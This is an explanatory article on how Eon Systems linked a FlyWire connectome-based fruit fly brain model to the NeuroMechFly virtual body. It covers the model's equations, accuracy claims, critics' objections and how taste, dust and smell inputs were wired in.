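# How Eon Systems connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a virtual body

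## The March 2026 demonstration and the biology behind it

The embodied fly is a computer simulation in which a model of a fruit fly's brain sends commands to a model of its body, and the body's contacts with a virtual world feed back into the brain model. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, presented it in March 2026. The company works on whole-brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's activity in software neuron by neuron, and hopes to move on to the mouse and eventually the human brain. Neuroscientists have studied the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for decades because its brain is small enough to map in full but supports learning, navigation and courtship.

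In the video, a virtual fly walks over sand toward food, which Eon drew as slices of banana. According to Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), invisible taste cues guide the fly there. Virtual dust builds up on its body along the way. The fly stops, rubs its front legs over its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Tangermann, in *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, describes the meal as a drink from a small bowl, taken with the labellum, the pad at the tip of the fly's proboscis.

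All this happens on the left of the screen. On the right, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly brain flickers above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation", according to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The dots probably don't show the activity that steers the fly, though most viewers would assume they do. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique from a group that promotes research on brain emulation, attributes them to a separate model of the fly's visual system, and the essay does the same. Eon Systems did not specify in its post which model the dots plot, but it did call the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the body does. If the critics are right, the dots show a real computation that runs in step with the fly but has almost no influence on whether it stops, turns or eats.

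### The announcements and the team

Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder and founding advisor, posted the first clip on X. Post numbers on X encode the time of posting, and the announcement link in *Eon Systems Demonstrates Full Brain Emulation Controlling a Simulated Body* (2026) corresponds to 09:41 UTC on 7 March 2026. Barrientos gives the same day in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*. Wissner-Gross also wrote a longer piece, "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload", for his Substack newsletter, The Innermost Loop. It was out by the next morning, when Clark (2026) quoted it to a mailing list in *The First whole-brain emulation*. An extract on the website Human Progress contains the article's central claim, that no earlier whole-brain emulation had joined sensing and acting in a complete circuit.

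Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, followed on 8 March with a thread on X and a different cut of the video. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". He also listed two limitations. Nobody had scanned the body that belonged to the mapped brain, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive its muscles. The neuron model also has no rule for changing connections with experience, so the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories.

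The posts reached millions of people because of the word "uploaded", and several neuroscientists objected that Eon had shown nothing of the kind. Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from the technology site The Verge, recounts how its reporter asked Andregg for more information and received a link to a post that Eon had just published. That post, dated 10 March, is Eon's fullest account of how the system works, and it is far more cautious than the thread. The team describes a work in progress that integrates existing models, and does not call the fly an upload.

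The technical post credits Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu with the work. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, is also the first author of the 2024 *Nature* paper that introduced the brain model used in the demonstration. He has since told a reporter that he prefers the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

Specialists had seen the project before the public did. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, recalls in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon presented a poster about the virtual fly at the 2025 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. Early that year, the company had also approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration, but they did not end up working together.

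### Neurons, connectomes and the nerve cord

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Many neurons send signals as spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike along its axon, the cell's output fibre. The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on the next. An excitatory neuron brings its targets closer to their thresholds, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to fire.

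A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) represents it as a large table, or matrix, *A*, in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them. If researchers also know which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, they can make the entries positive or negative to match.

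Eon's brain model is based on FlyWire, the connectome of one adult female fly's brain, which a consortium led from Princeton University completed in 2024. To make such a map, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people find and correct its mistakes. Mineault puts that labour at 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire.

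The finished table gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross it or how readily the receiving neuron fires. A simulation needs these values, so anyone building one from a connectome has to take them from other experiments or assume them.

There is still good reason to try this with a fly. Fly brains closely resemble one another, and Mineault points out that wiring accounts for much of what their circuits do, whereas circuits in the mammalian cortex depend more on learning. His example is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons with a patch of activity that tracks the fly's heading. As the fly turns, the connections between these neurons shift the patch around the ring. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about what such a circuit does from a map of its connections.

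FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the other large part of the central nervous system, which runs through the body behind the head. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) compares the cord to the spinal cord of vertebrates. More than a thousand descending neurons connect the brain to the cord through axons that run down the neck. Inside the cord, thousands of other neurons turn these signals into commands for coordinated movement and pass them to motor neurons, which drive the muscles.

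When the brain sends a descending signal for forward walking, the nerve cord determines when each of the six legs lifts, swings and lands. A simulation of the FlyWire brain can therefore compute whether a descending neuron fires, but it contains none of the nerve cord circuitry that the neuron would act on. Andregg was referring to this gap when he wrote that Eon could not trace the motor neurons.

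His remark holds for the legs and wings, but not for every muscle. The motor neurons of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, are in the brain, so FlyWire includes them. One of them, MN9, helps extend the proboscis, and Eon uses its simulated activity as the signal for feeding. The simulated wiring for feeding therefore runs from taste to a motor neuron, while the wiring for walking and front-leg grooming stops at the neck, where other software has to take over.

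### Three published models in one loop

Eon assembled the fly from three models that other groups, or Shiu and his earlier colleagues, had already published. The brain model, from the 2024 *Nature* paper, treats each of roughly 140,000 neurons in FlyWire as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple unit that sums its inputs, lets the sum decay over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. The visual model, which Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published the same year, reproduces the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. According to TuragaLab, which distributes the code, it is a network of 64 cell types whose connections come from a connectome. The body model is NeuroMechFly v2, in which Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) gave a jointed, physically simulated fly artificial senses. The MuJoCo physics engine computes the forces, contacts and motion.

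Eon joined these into a closed loop, in which the fly's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes how it moves. Eon divides the loop into four parts, which the grooming episode in the video illustrates. First, an event in the virtual world activates particular sensory neurons in the brain model. In the video, dust on the antennae activates the neurons that detect touch there. Second, the brain model computes how that activity spreads through the connectome. Third, software reads the activity of the readout, a small set of neurons that Eon selected in advance, and converts it into a simple command such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom". In this case the descending neurons for antennal grooming are active, so a controller, which is software attached to the body model, moves the front legs over the antennae. Fourth, the movement changes what the body senses, and the new sensory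 state goes back to the brain model.

The brain model calculates its response to the latest input, then the body moves for 15 milliseconds of simulated time before the two exchange data again. If the fly touches something between exchanges, the contact can't affect the brain model until the next one. Eon concedes that exchanging data every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon Systems had to supply some parts of the model itself, mostly the mappings between brain and body. The team had to decide how strongly a given amount of sugar or dust should drive a given sensory neuron, and how much a burst of spikes in a steering neuron should turn the fly. The connectome doesn't contain these values, and Eon acknowledges that the team chose them by hand and somewhat arbitrarily.

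No earlier system in this line of work had let a model of the entire fly brain control a simulated body and receive sensory signals from it. Shiu's brain model had reproduced parts of the feeding and grooming circuits, but it had no body. NeuroMechFly v2 had a body that could act on its simulated senses. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, reports that NeuroMechFly v2's developers had also run a connectome-based visual model alongside it to infer the activity of the fly's visual neurons during walking. Vaxenburg and colleagues had built a virtual fly that walked and flew under the control of a trained artificial network that used no connectome. OpenWorm, an older project, aimed to simulate a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons.

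*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay critical of Eon, says nobody in the field would have objected if the company had announced the first closed loop between connectome-based brain and body models. The demonstrated behaviour was less novel. The essay includes a video from the NeuroMechFly v2 paper in which a virtual fly does something very similar without a connectome.

### What Eon has released

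Outsiders can watch the videos, read the posts and download a brain model, but they cannot download the embodied fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model, which derives from the 2024 paper, on the code-sharing site GitHub, but had not released the connection to the body.

A hobbyist who tried to rebuild the demonstration on a laptop came to the same conclusion. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how the hobbyist found Eon's code for the brain with "no integration, no body", connected it to NeuroMechFly and filled in the rest from the technical post and published data on individual neurons. After three days, the result was a five-second clip of a fly that shuffled forward in little hops and turned slightly left. The hobbyist first thought that the taste of sugar had made it walk, then realised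 that the forward motion came from a neuron called P9, which the code stimulated directly. An attempt at grooming made the front legs flail, which looked nothing like a fly cleaning itself. One amateur's failure is weak evidence about Eon's system, but it suggests that the public parts do not work together without further effort, and that a good part of the result depends on the unpublished mappings between brain and body.

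The missing details leave even basic descriptions of the system unsettled. Wissner-Gross told readers that the fly was not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", reinforcement learning being a method that trains a program by trial, error and reward. But The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to train its networks to walk like a fly. In the technical post, Eon writes that it slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly walking controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies. The last two accounts may be compatible, because reinforcement learning can train a controller to imitate recorded movement, as Vaxenburg and colleagues did, but nobody outside the company can check this without the code.

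Andregg did not define the 91% figure in his thread, and the technical post does not mention it. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, complained to The Verge about the missing explanation and said a claim of this size called for a document that "should spell out the whole approach in specifics". Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory helped to develop the visual model, told The Transmitter that without such specifics it is unclear whether Eon's fly is any more accurate than one with a random network in place of the brain.

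Eon does not appear to have published a paper on the demonstration since. In November 2026 the preprint *The cyborg fly* (2026), a related study of a simulated fly, still cited a page on the company's website for the demonstration.

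## The brain model: how spikes spread through the wiring diagram

Eon started from a brain model that anyone can inspect, described by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They wanted to know how much of a fly's response to taste and touch they could predict from the connectome and very little else. They gave every neuron the same simple equations, took the connections from FlyWire and never adjusted them to make the network perform a task. The brain model has one adjustable parameter, compared with 734, by their count, in the visual model that Eon also uses.

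### From synapse counts to weights

Each connection has a weight, which is the size of the push that one spike gives the receiving neuron. For a connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, the weight is

*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *s*<sub>j</sub> × *A*<sub>ij</sub> × 0.275 mV

Here *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the synapse count in the connectome's table, and *s*<sub>j</sub> is +1 if neuron *j* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Every synapse in the model has the same strength, and 20 synapses from one neuron onto another give a connection weight of 5.5 millivolts (mV) if the first neuron is excitatory, or −5.5 mV if it is inhibitory.

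The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. Nobody has measured the transmitter for every neuron in FlyWire. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the paper that introduced the map, the map's transmitter labels are predictions by Nils Eckstein and colleagues. Their machine-learning classifier assigns each synapse one of six transmitters from its appearance in the electron-microscope images. Shiu and colleagues made a neuron inhibitory if the likeliest transmitter was GABA or glutamate at more than half of its output sites, and excitatory otherwise.

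About 24% of the neurons were classified as glutamatergic, so the model depends heavily on the decision to treat glutamate as inhibitory. In flies, glutamate can be either inhibitory or excitatory. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although it does in real flies.

The classifier also makes mistakes. One affected the network in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same neuron model to a different fly's wiring. A large neuron called APL releases GABA and inhibits the cells that encode odours. The classifier had labelled it as releasing acetylcholine, so in that network it excited those cells.

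Shiu and colleagues fitted only one parameter, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes per second would bring MN9, the proboscis motor neuron, to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's strong response to sugar is therefore partly a result of the fitting, and better evidence for the model comes from which other neurons respond and which of them matter.

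### The two equations

Two quantities describe a neuron at any moment. One is *v*, the voltage across its membrane. The other is *g*, a running total of recent synaptic input, also in millivolts. They change according to

20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)

5 ms × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

With no input, *v* stays at *v*<sub>rest</sub>, which is −52 mV. When another neuron fires, its spike takes 1.8 ms to arrive and then changes *g* by the weight of the connection. *g* then decays with a time constant of 5 ms, while *v* responds to *g* with a time constant of 20 ms. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires. Its voltage then drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms, so the neuron cannot fire again during this refractory period.

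Without outside input, the whole network is silent. To simulate a taste, the experimenter picks the sensory neurons and a firing rate, and a random process makes them fire at that rate on average. *The cyborg fly* gives the size of each artificial input pulse as 250 times the weight of one synapse, or about 69 mV. A neuron needs only 7 mV to fire, so every pulse produces a spike.

### How many synapses it takes to fire a neuron

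Suppose a single spike reaches a resting neuron through a connection of weight *w*. The input *g* jumps to *w* and then decays as *w*e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>, with *t* in milliseconds. Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives the rise in voltage:

*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub> = (*w*/3) × (e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>)

The factor of one third is 5/(20 − 5). The voltage peaks after (20/3) × ln 4, or about 9.2 ms, when the two exponentials are 0.6300 and 0.1575. Their difference, divided by three, is 0.1575, so the voltage rises by at most about 0.16 of the weight. The rise is this small because most of the input has faded before the slow membrane can respond to it.

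A spike arriving through one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.275 × 0.1575, or 0.0433 mV. A resting neuron is 7 mV below threshold, so a single spike can make it fire only by arriving through about 162 synapses at once (7 ÷ 0.0433).

Very few connections are nearly that strong. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which describes a version of the model for an experimental brain-like chip, groups roughly 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, so the average connection has just over three synapses. About 50 neurons with connections of average strength to the same target would have to fire together to make it fire.

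Repeated spikes make this easier, because each one arrives before the effect of the last has died away. Solving the same equations for a few patterns of input through one connection gives these thresholds:

| Input | Peak rise in voltage, as a share of *w* | Synapses needed to reach threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One spike | 0.16 | 162 |
| Two spikes, 10 ms apart | 0.28 | 90 |
| Steady train at 100 Hz | 0.52 | 49 |
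| Steady train at 200 Hz | 1.01 | 26 |

A neuron's input adds up across the neurons that connect to it and across their repeated spikes. If 16 neurons each fire at 100 Hz and each has an average connection to the same target, their roughly 50 synapses are together enough to make it fire. Spikes from inhibitory neurons subtract from the target's total input in the same way.

This is why activity in the model stays local. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 Hz, only 45 neurons in the whole brain fired. At 200 Hz, 455 did. Minnick and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested pathways onto identified neurons. Signals reached the target at some level of drive if the pathway supplied about 2% or more of the target's input synapses.

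### Tests in living flies

Shiu and colleagues began with feeding because FlyWire contains the whole feeding circuit. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the normal response in flies. Silencing three of those five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, the team's threshold for predicting an effect.

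The largest test used optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. For each of 106 neuron types in the brain's feeding region, the team switched on the neurons in ten flies and watched whether the flies extended the rostrum, the segment of the proboscis that MN9 lifts. The people scoring the flies did not know which type they were testing. In the model, the team drove the same neurons at 50 Hz and noted whether MN9 fired at all.

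| | Flies extended the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model also contradicted earlier work that had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low concentrations of salt. It predicted that these neurons suppress MN9. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. Strong sugar overcame the effect, as in the model, whereas bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to both weak and strong sugar.

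The team imaged two types of neuron that fired in the model when it received water input, and both responded to water in flies. They then silenced six types that were necessary for the response to water in the model, and five were also necessary in flies. Of five other types that responded to water but were unnecessary in the model, four were also unnecessary in flies.

The team also simulated a separate circuit for antennal grooming. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to two kinds of neuron in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2, which connect to the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. When the team activated 147 of the touch neurons in the model, all four kinds responded. Of the 300 most active neurons, only aBN1 and aDN2 could make aDN1 fire at more than 2 Hz.

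The team also found a case in which synapse counts alone would have been misleading. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, the first group activated aBN1 strongly and the second hardly at all, apparently because the second also excites neurons that inhibit aBN1. Imaging in flies confirmed the difference, but it recorded only one neuron's activity, and the paper includes no new test of whether flies groom as predicted.

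To test whether the wiring mattered, the team randomly reassigned the connection weights. Sugar input at 100 Hz made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real weights, but in only one of 100 shuffled networks. The comparison somewhat favours the real network, because the team had fitted the model's synapse strength to it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a companion study as further support for the model. In that study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to identify neurons that make a walking fly stop.

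### Where "95%" and "91% behavior accuracy" come from

Two accuracy figures circulated with Eon's video. Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a passage reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly.

The first figure probably comes from the optogenetic test. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (10 that affected the rostrum and 91 that didn't), which is 95%, though Shiu and colleagues wrote only "greater than 90%". The score is less impressive than it sounds, because 92 of the types had no effect on the rostrum, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right in 87% of cases. Better evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

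The second figure matches the paper's overall score, which is that 91% of the 164 predictions the team could check against experiments were correct. That score includes the optogenetic test, which had many easy negatives, and falls to 84% without that test. Some of the predictions concerned results that were already known, such as the ten sugar-responsive types. The score did not depend much on the fitted parameter. When the team made every synapse 30% stronger or weaker and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell to 88% or 85%.

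Both figures come from tests of a brain model that had no body, so they don't describe the embodied fly. The tests covered which neurons respond to taste or touch, and which of them drive or block a given output, but not how a fly walks, steers toward food or moves its legs when it grooms. Eon Systems would have to compare the embodied fly's movements with those of real flies to give it an accuracy score, and it reported no such comparison in its technical post. Andregg attributed the result to the connections, their synapse counts, the excitatory and inhibitory labels, and the simple neuron equations, all of which belong to the 2024 brain model.

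Another reason not to carry the score over is that Shiu and colleagues averaged 30 one-second simulations, while Eon's virtual body needs a number every 15 ms. In 15 ms, a neuron firing at 67 Hz produces one spike on average, and sometimes none. Eon has not explained how it smooths such a signal. Shiu and colleagues also warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, and trusted only broad differences between conditions.

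### Reruns of the model and the different neuron counts

Other researchers have since rerun the brain model and obtained much the same results. In *The cyborg fly*, MN9 fired at 66.5 Hz in a separately written program when the sugar input was 100 Hz, compared with 67.0 Hz in the published model. With 200 Hz input, the rates were 91.3 and 93.3 Hz. The match shows that the published equations and parameters are enough to reproduce the result, but not that MN9 fires at those rates in a real fly.

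In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) tested whether 13 of the 2024 results held in a modified version of the model that ignored connections of fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell pathway. Eight results held fully, three held partly and two failed. Asis suspects that one failed because dropping the weak connections reduced the response to weak sugar. With the original connections and signs, the model passed four of the five tests that Asis repeated. It failed the fifth because one motor neuron's firing rate fell by 5.2 Hz, which was within the usual variation between runs but outside the limit Asis had set in advance.

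Reports on Eon's fly give different numbers of neurons, mainly because FlyWire grew as people checked more of it. The figure in the abstract of the 2024 paper is "more than 125,000", which The Decoder and Carboncopies Foundation repeated. The published model has exactly 127,400 neurons, all those that people had proofread in release 630 of the map. The complete connectome of October 2024 has 139,255, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Eon rounds this to "approximately 140,000", and The New York Times (2024) slightly overstated it as "over 140,000".

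Eon says the Shiu model has 140,000 neurons, which is true only of versions built on a later release of the map. Asis, for example, simulated 139,248 neurons from release 783. Eon may have switched to that release, or it may have quoted the size of the finished map.

### What the model leaves out

Shiu and colleagues published a list of what they had omitted, and Eon repeats much of it. The omissions affect behaviour in different ways.

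The model treats each neuron as a single point. Real neurons have long branches, and the effect of a synapse depends on where it sits and which neighbouring synapses are active. The model also gives every neuron the same threshold and time constants, and treats them all as spiking, although some fly neurons do not spike. It can still predict which neurons respond to a stimulus, but its predictions of their firing rates and timing are much less reliable. Anyone writing software to convert those rates into walking or turning speeds has to correct for the error by hand.

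Many real neurons fire even without a stimulus, but the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model failed to predict that activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which excites MN9. In a fly, activating Phantom could therefore stop the second neuron from suppressing the third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom doesn't affect MN9. The model also can't start a movement without input, so if the virtual fly walks without sensing anything, something the programmer added must be driving it.

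**Gap junctions** are direct electrical links between neurons, and the images behind FlyWire do not show them. They matter for both smell and escape. When Asis drove eight odour channels one at a time, they activated nearly the same neurons at the next stage, with an average overlap of 0.96 (1 means identical). The model's responses to different odours were almost indistinguishable until Asis reversed the sign of the 44 neurons responsible and strengthened a later set of connections eightfold. In the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used for escape, the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers take-off, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump. The signal did not get through until they added an artificial link worth 104 synapses on each side.

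Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and small proteins called neuropeptides can change how a circuit responds for long periods. The model has no neuropeptides, and it treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as ordinary excitatory cells. Shiu and colleagues traced one of the model's errors to the missing neuropeptides. A cell type called Usnea is necessary for feeding in flies but appeared unimportant in the model. The team blocked a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, and the flies fed as poorly as if those cells had been silenced.

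In flies, hunger changes how the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to respond, and thirst does the same for water. The brain model includes neither hunger nor thirst. Apart from random variation, it responds the same way to a given amount of sugar however much the fly has eaten, so a virtual fly cannot become full unless someone adds a rule for it.

With fixed weights, the virtual fly cannot learn from experience. Asis tested a way to add one kind of memory. In flies, dopamine released during a punishment weakens the connections from the neurons that encode the current odour to output neurons that promote approach. Asis allowed 18,674 such connections to change by this rule and left the rest of the brain fixed. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz, while they kept most of their response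 to an odour that was not paired with punishment.

Asis had to write the learning rule and inject the punishment directly into 12 dopamine neurons, because the model has no sense of pain. This version could not learn from food. Sugar input activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons in the group that signals reward, although another team, using stronger synapses, had reported a response in about 200 of them.

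## Sensory inputs: taste, dust, smell and sight

The brain model is inactive until something stimulates its sensory neurons, so the virtual fly's behaviour depends on the input Eon gives them. MuJoCo computes whether a foot is touching food, but the brain model takes spikes as input, so software between the two has to determine which sensory neurons respond to an event and how fast they fire.

Researchers have identified many of the sensory neurons in FlyWire, so biology can settle which ones should respond. How fast they should fire is much less certain. Eon Systems counts this among the unsolved problems of joining a brain to a body, and has not published the rates that its team picked by hand. *The cyborg fly* gives a better idea of what such rules look like. That study ran two connectomes that include the nerve cord, BANC from a female fly and MaleCNS from a male, in the same kind of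 body. Its rules for a walking fly are roughly these:

| Sense | What the software measures | How the sensory neurons respond |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Contact between food and the tip of the proboscis or a foot | Fire at up to 100 Hz |
| Smell | Odour concentration at each antenna | Fire faster as the concentration rises, then level off |
| Sound and wind | Rotation of the antenna | Five groups follow either its steady position or its vibration |
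| Touch on the head | Contact with a leg tip or a probe | Respond at first, then adapt with a time constant of 277 ms |
| Leg position and movement | Joint angle and velocity | Fire at up to 200 Hz |
| Leg load | Contact force | Reach 200 Hz at one third of body weight |
| Sight | Activity of the matching cell in a visual model | Fire at a rate set by that activity |

Once the software has a rate, it generates spikes at random. At 100 Hz, a neuron has a 1% chance of firing in each 0.1 ms step. Over the 15 ms between Eon's exchanges of data, it would fire 1.5 times on average, and about 22% of the time it would not fire at all. Activating a whole group of neurons evens out this variation. The program in *The cyborg fly* reads its sensors every millisecond, much more often than Eon's does.

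The chosen rate can determine whether a behaviour happens. When Minnick and colleagues drove the sugar neurons in BANC at 200 Hz, the proboscis motor neuron MN9 fired at 1.9 Hz. At 100 Hz or below it did not fire, although the same input makes MN9 fire strongly in the FlyWire model. In *The cyborg fly*, leg joints resisted a push when the leg's sensors could fire at up to 200 Hz, but not when the limit was 100 Hz. The paper describes the 200 Hz limit as a guess.

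Shiu and colleagues found that silencing a single neuron in the feeding circuit usually reduced MN9's firing most when the sugar input was weak, because strong input could reach MN9 by other routes. A high input rate therefore makes feeding more reliable, but probably also less sensitive to the details of the wiring. Eon has not said whether it adjusted its rates until the fly ate and groomed on cue. If it did, those behaviours are weaker evidence about the connectome than if it had fixed the rates in advance.

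### Taste

Flies taste with their feet as well as with the proboscis, but NeuroMechFly v2 has no built-in sense of taste. In *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues list the readings it supplies: light, odour, contact with the ground, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Eon appears to have based taste on contact. When a leg or the proboscis touches food, the software activates taste neurons in the brain model.

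Eon can activate several kinds of these neurons, including sugar neurons, which promote feeding, and bitter neurons, which suppress it. Signals from the two reach almost entirely separate sets of cells. Shiu and colleagues compared sugar input strong enough to make MN9 fire at 40 Hz with bitter input just strong enough to cut that to 1 Hz, and only two neurons responded to both. A virtual fly could therefore distinguish sweet from bitter food quite easily, although the demonstration contains only attractive food. Sugar and water overlap far more. At matched strengths, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common.

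The brain model also preserves some information about which side the food is on. Sugar on one side activates the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis toward food. Shiu and colleagues mostly stimulated the left side, because its taste neurons were reconstructed more completely. A walking fly needs taste input from both sides. Unless later corrections to FlyWire removed this difference, equal amounts of sugar on the left and right would produce unequal input, and Eon would have to compensate.

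Real flies also extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, but this is harder to explain from the wiring. In BANC, the sugar neurons of the labellum supply 7.6% of MN9's input synapses through 38 intermediate neurons, according to Minnick and colleagues, while those of the legs supply 0.02%. *The cyborg fly* reports the same problem in both of its connectomes. Sugar neurons on the labellum reach MN9 in two steps, but those on the legs need three or four, and over three steps they excite MN9 20 to 500 times more weakly per cell. Sugar under the simulated fly's feet never made MN9 fire.

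Eon writes that taste on the legs activates "taste inputs of the brain", without specifying which ones. If stepping on food activates the neurons of the labellum, the virtual fly will feed, but only because the software has sent the signal through the mouth's neurons. If it activates the leg's own neurons, the results from BANC and MaleCNS suggest that MN9 would probably not fire. FlyWire is not enough to determine this, because it lacks the nerve cord, which would carry part of the leg's signal.

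### Dust

Eon calls the dust "fictive", and it seems to be a quantity that builds up while the fly walks rather than particles simulated in MuJoCo. The dust acts on the brain model through Johnston's organ, a cluster of movement-sensitive neurons inside the antenna. From there the signal spreads to the descending neurons for grooming. Eon has not published the rules for how the dust accumulates or how grooming removes it.

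The choice of neurons has good experimental support. In *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control* (2015), Hampel, Franconville and colleagues used flies with a heat-sensitive channel in selected neurons, so that warming the fly made those neurons fire. Flies with the channel in Johnston's organ groomed their antennae when warmed. The first strain also had the channel in some neurons of the central nervous system, which could have caused the grooming instead, so the team tested four more strains that targeted the same sensory neurons. Flies from all four strains also groomed.

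Hampel, Eichler and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct subpopulations of mechanosensory chordotonal organ neurons elicit grooming*, then divided the organ's neurons into groups that differ in anatomy and in what they respond to. Each group could trigger grooming alone. In the brain model, one group barely activates aBN1, a key neuron in the grooming circuit, so the groups aren't interchangeable. Eon cites this work but doesn't say which groups its dust activates, or at what rate.

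Johnston's organ also detects sound and wind, and some of the neurons that trigger grooming respond to vibration of the antenna. The brain model receives only spikes, so it can't distinguish dust from a breeze that activates the same cells. In *The cyborg fly*, wind activated the antennal grooming neurons in MaleCNS, though not in BANC.

Eon could have used a more physical signal, the bending of the antennae. Wang-Chen and colleagues divided each antenna of the body model into hinged segments whose angles the software can read. A leg that brushed the antenna would bend these hinges, as it does in a real fly, and the brain model could receive touch signals caused by the grooming itself. Eon describes only the dust as an input to these neurons.

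### Smell

NeuroMechFly v2 has virtual odour sensors on its antennae and on the maxillary palps, a pair of small organs near the mouth. In one published example, the strength of an odour falls with the square of the distance from its source, and the sensors sample it at their own positions. Wang-Chen and colleagues used the difference between left and right to steer:

*s* = −500 × (*I*<sub>left</sub> − *I*<sub>right</sub>) / mean intensity

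Here *I* is the intensity on each side and −500 is the gain for an attractive odour. The software then computes the turning bias as tanh(*s*²), which runs from 0 to 1, without simulating any neurons. If the odour is 0.2% stronger on one side, *s* has a size of 1 and the bias is 0.76, so a tiny difference produces a sharp turn.

Eon's post is inconsistent about whether the demonstration used smell. In one passage, the team writes that the body model already had simulated vision and olfaction, "which we have used". In another, it writes that olfaction "can similarly be implemented" by activating the right receptor neurons, which suggests nobody had yet done so. Eon says taste cues guided the fly to food in the video. Most likely, the team had tried the body's odour sensors at some point but did not connect them to the brain model for the demonstration.

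Connecting the smell inputs would take more than a list of receptor neurons. Asis found that the FlyWire brain model gives nearly the same response to different odours. Minnick and colleagues had a related problem with BANC. In their unmodified network, any odour activated about 68% of Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odours for learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Even a little odour could start this activity, which continued after the odour had gone. The team brought the response close to the natural range by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

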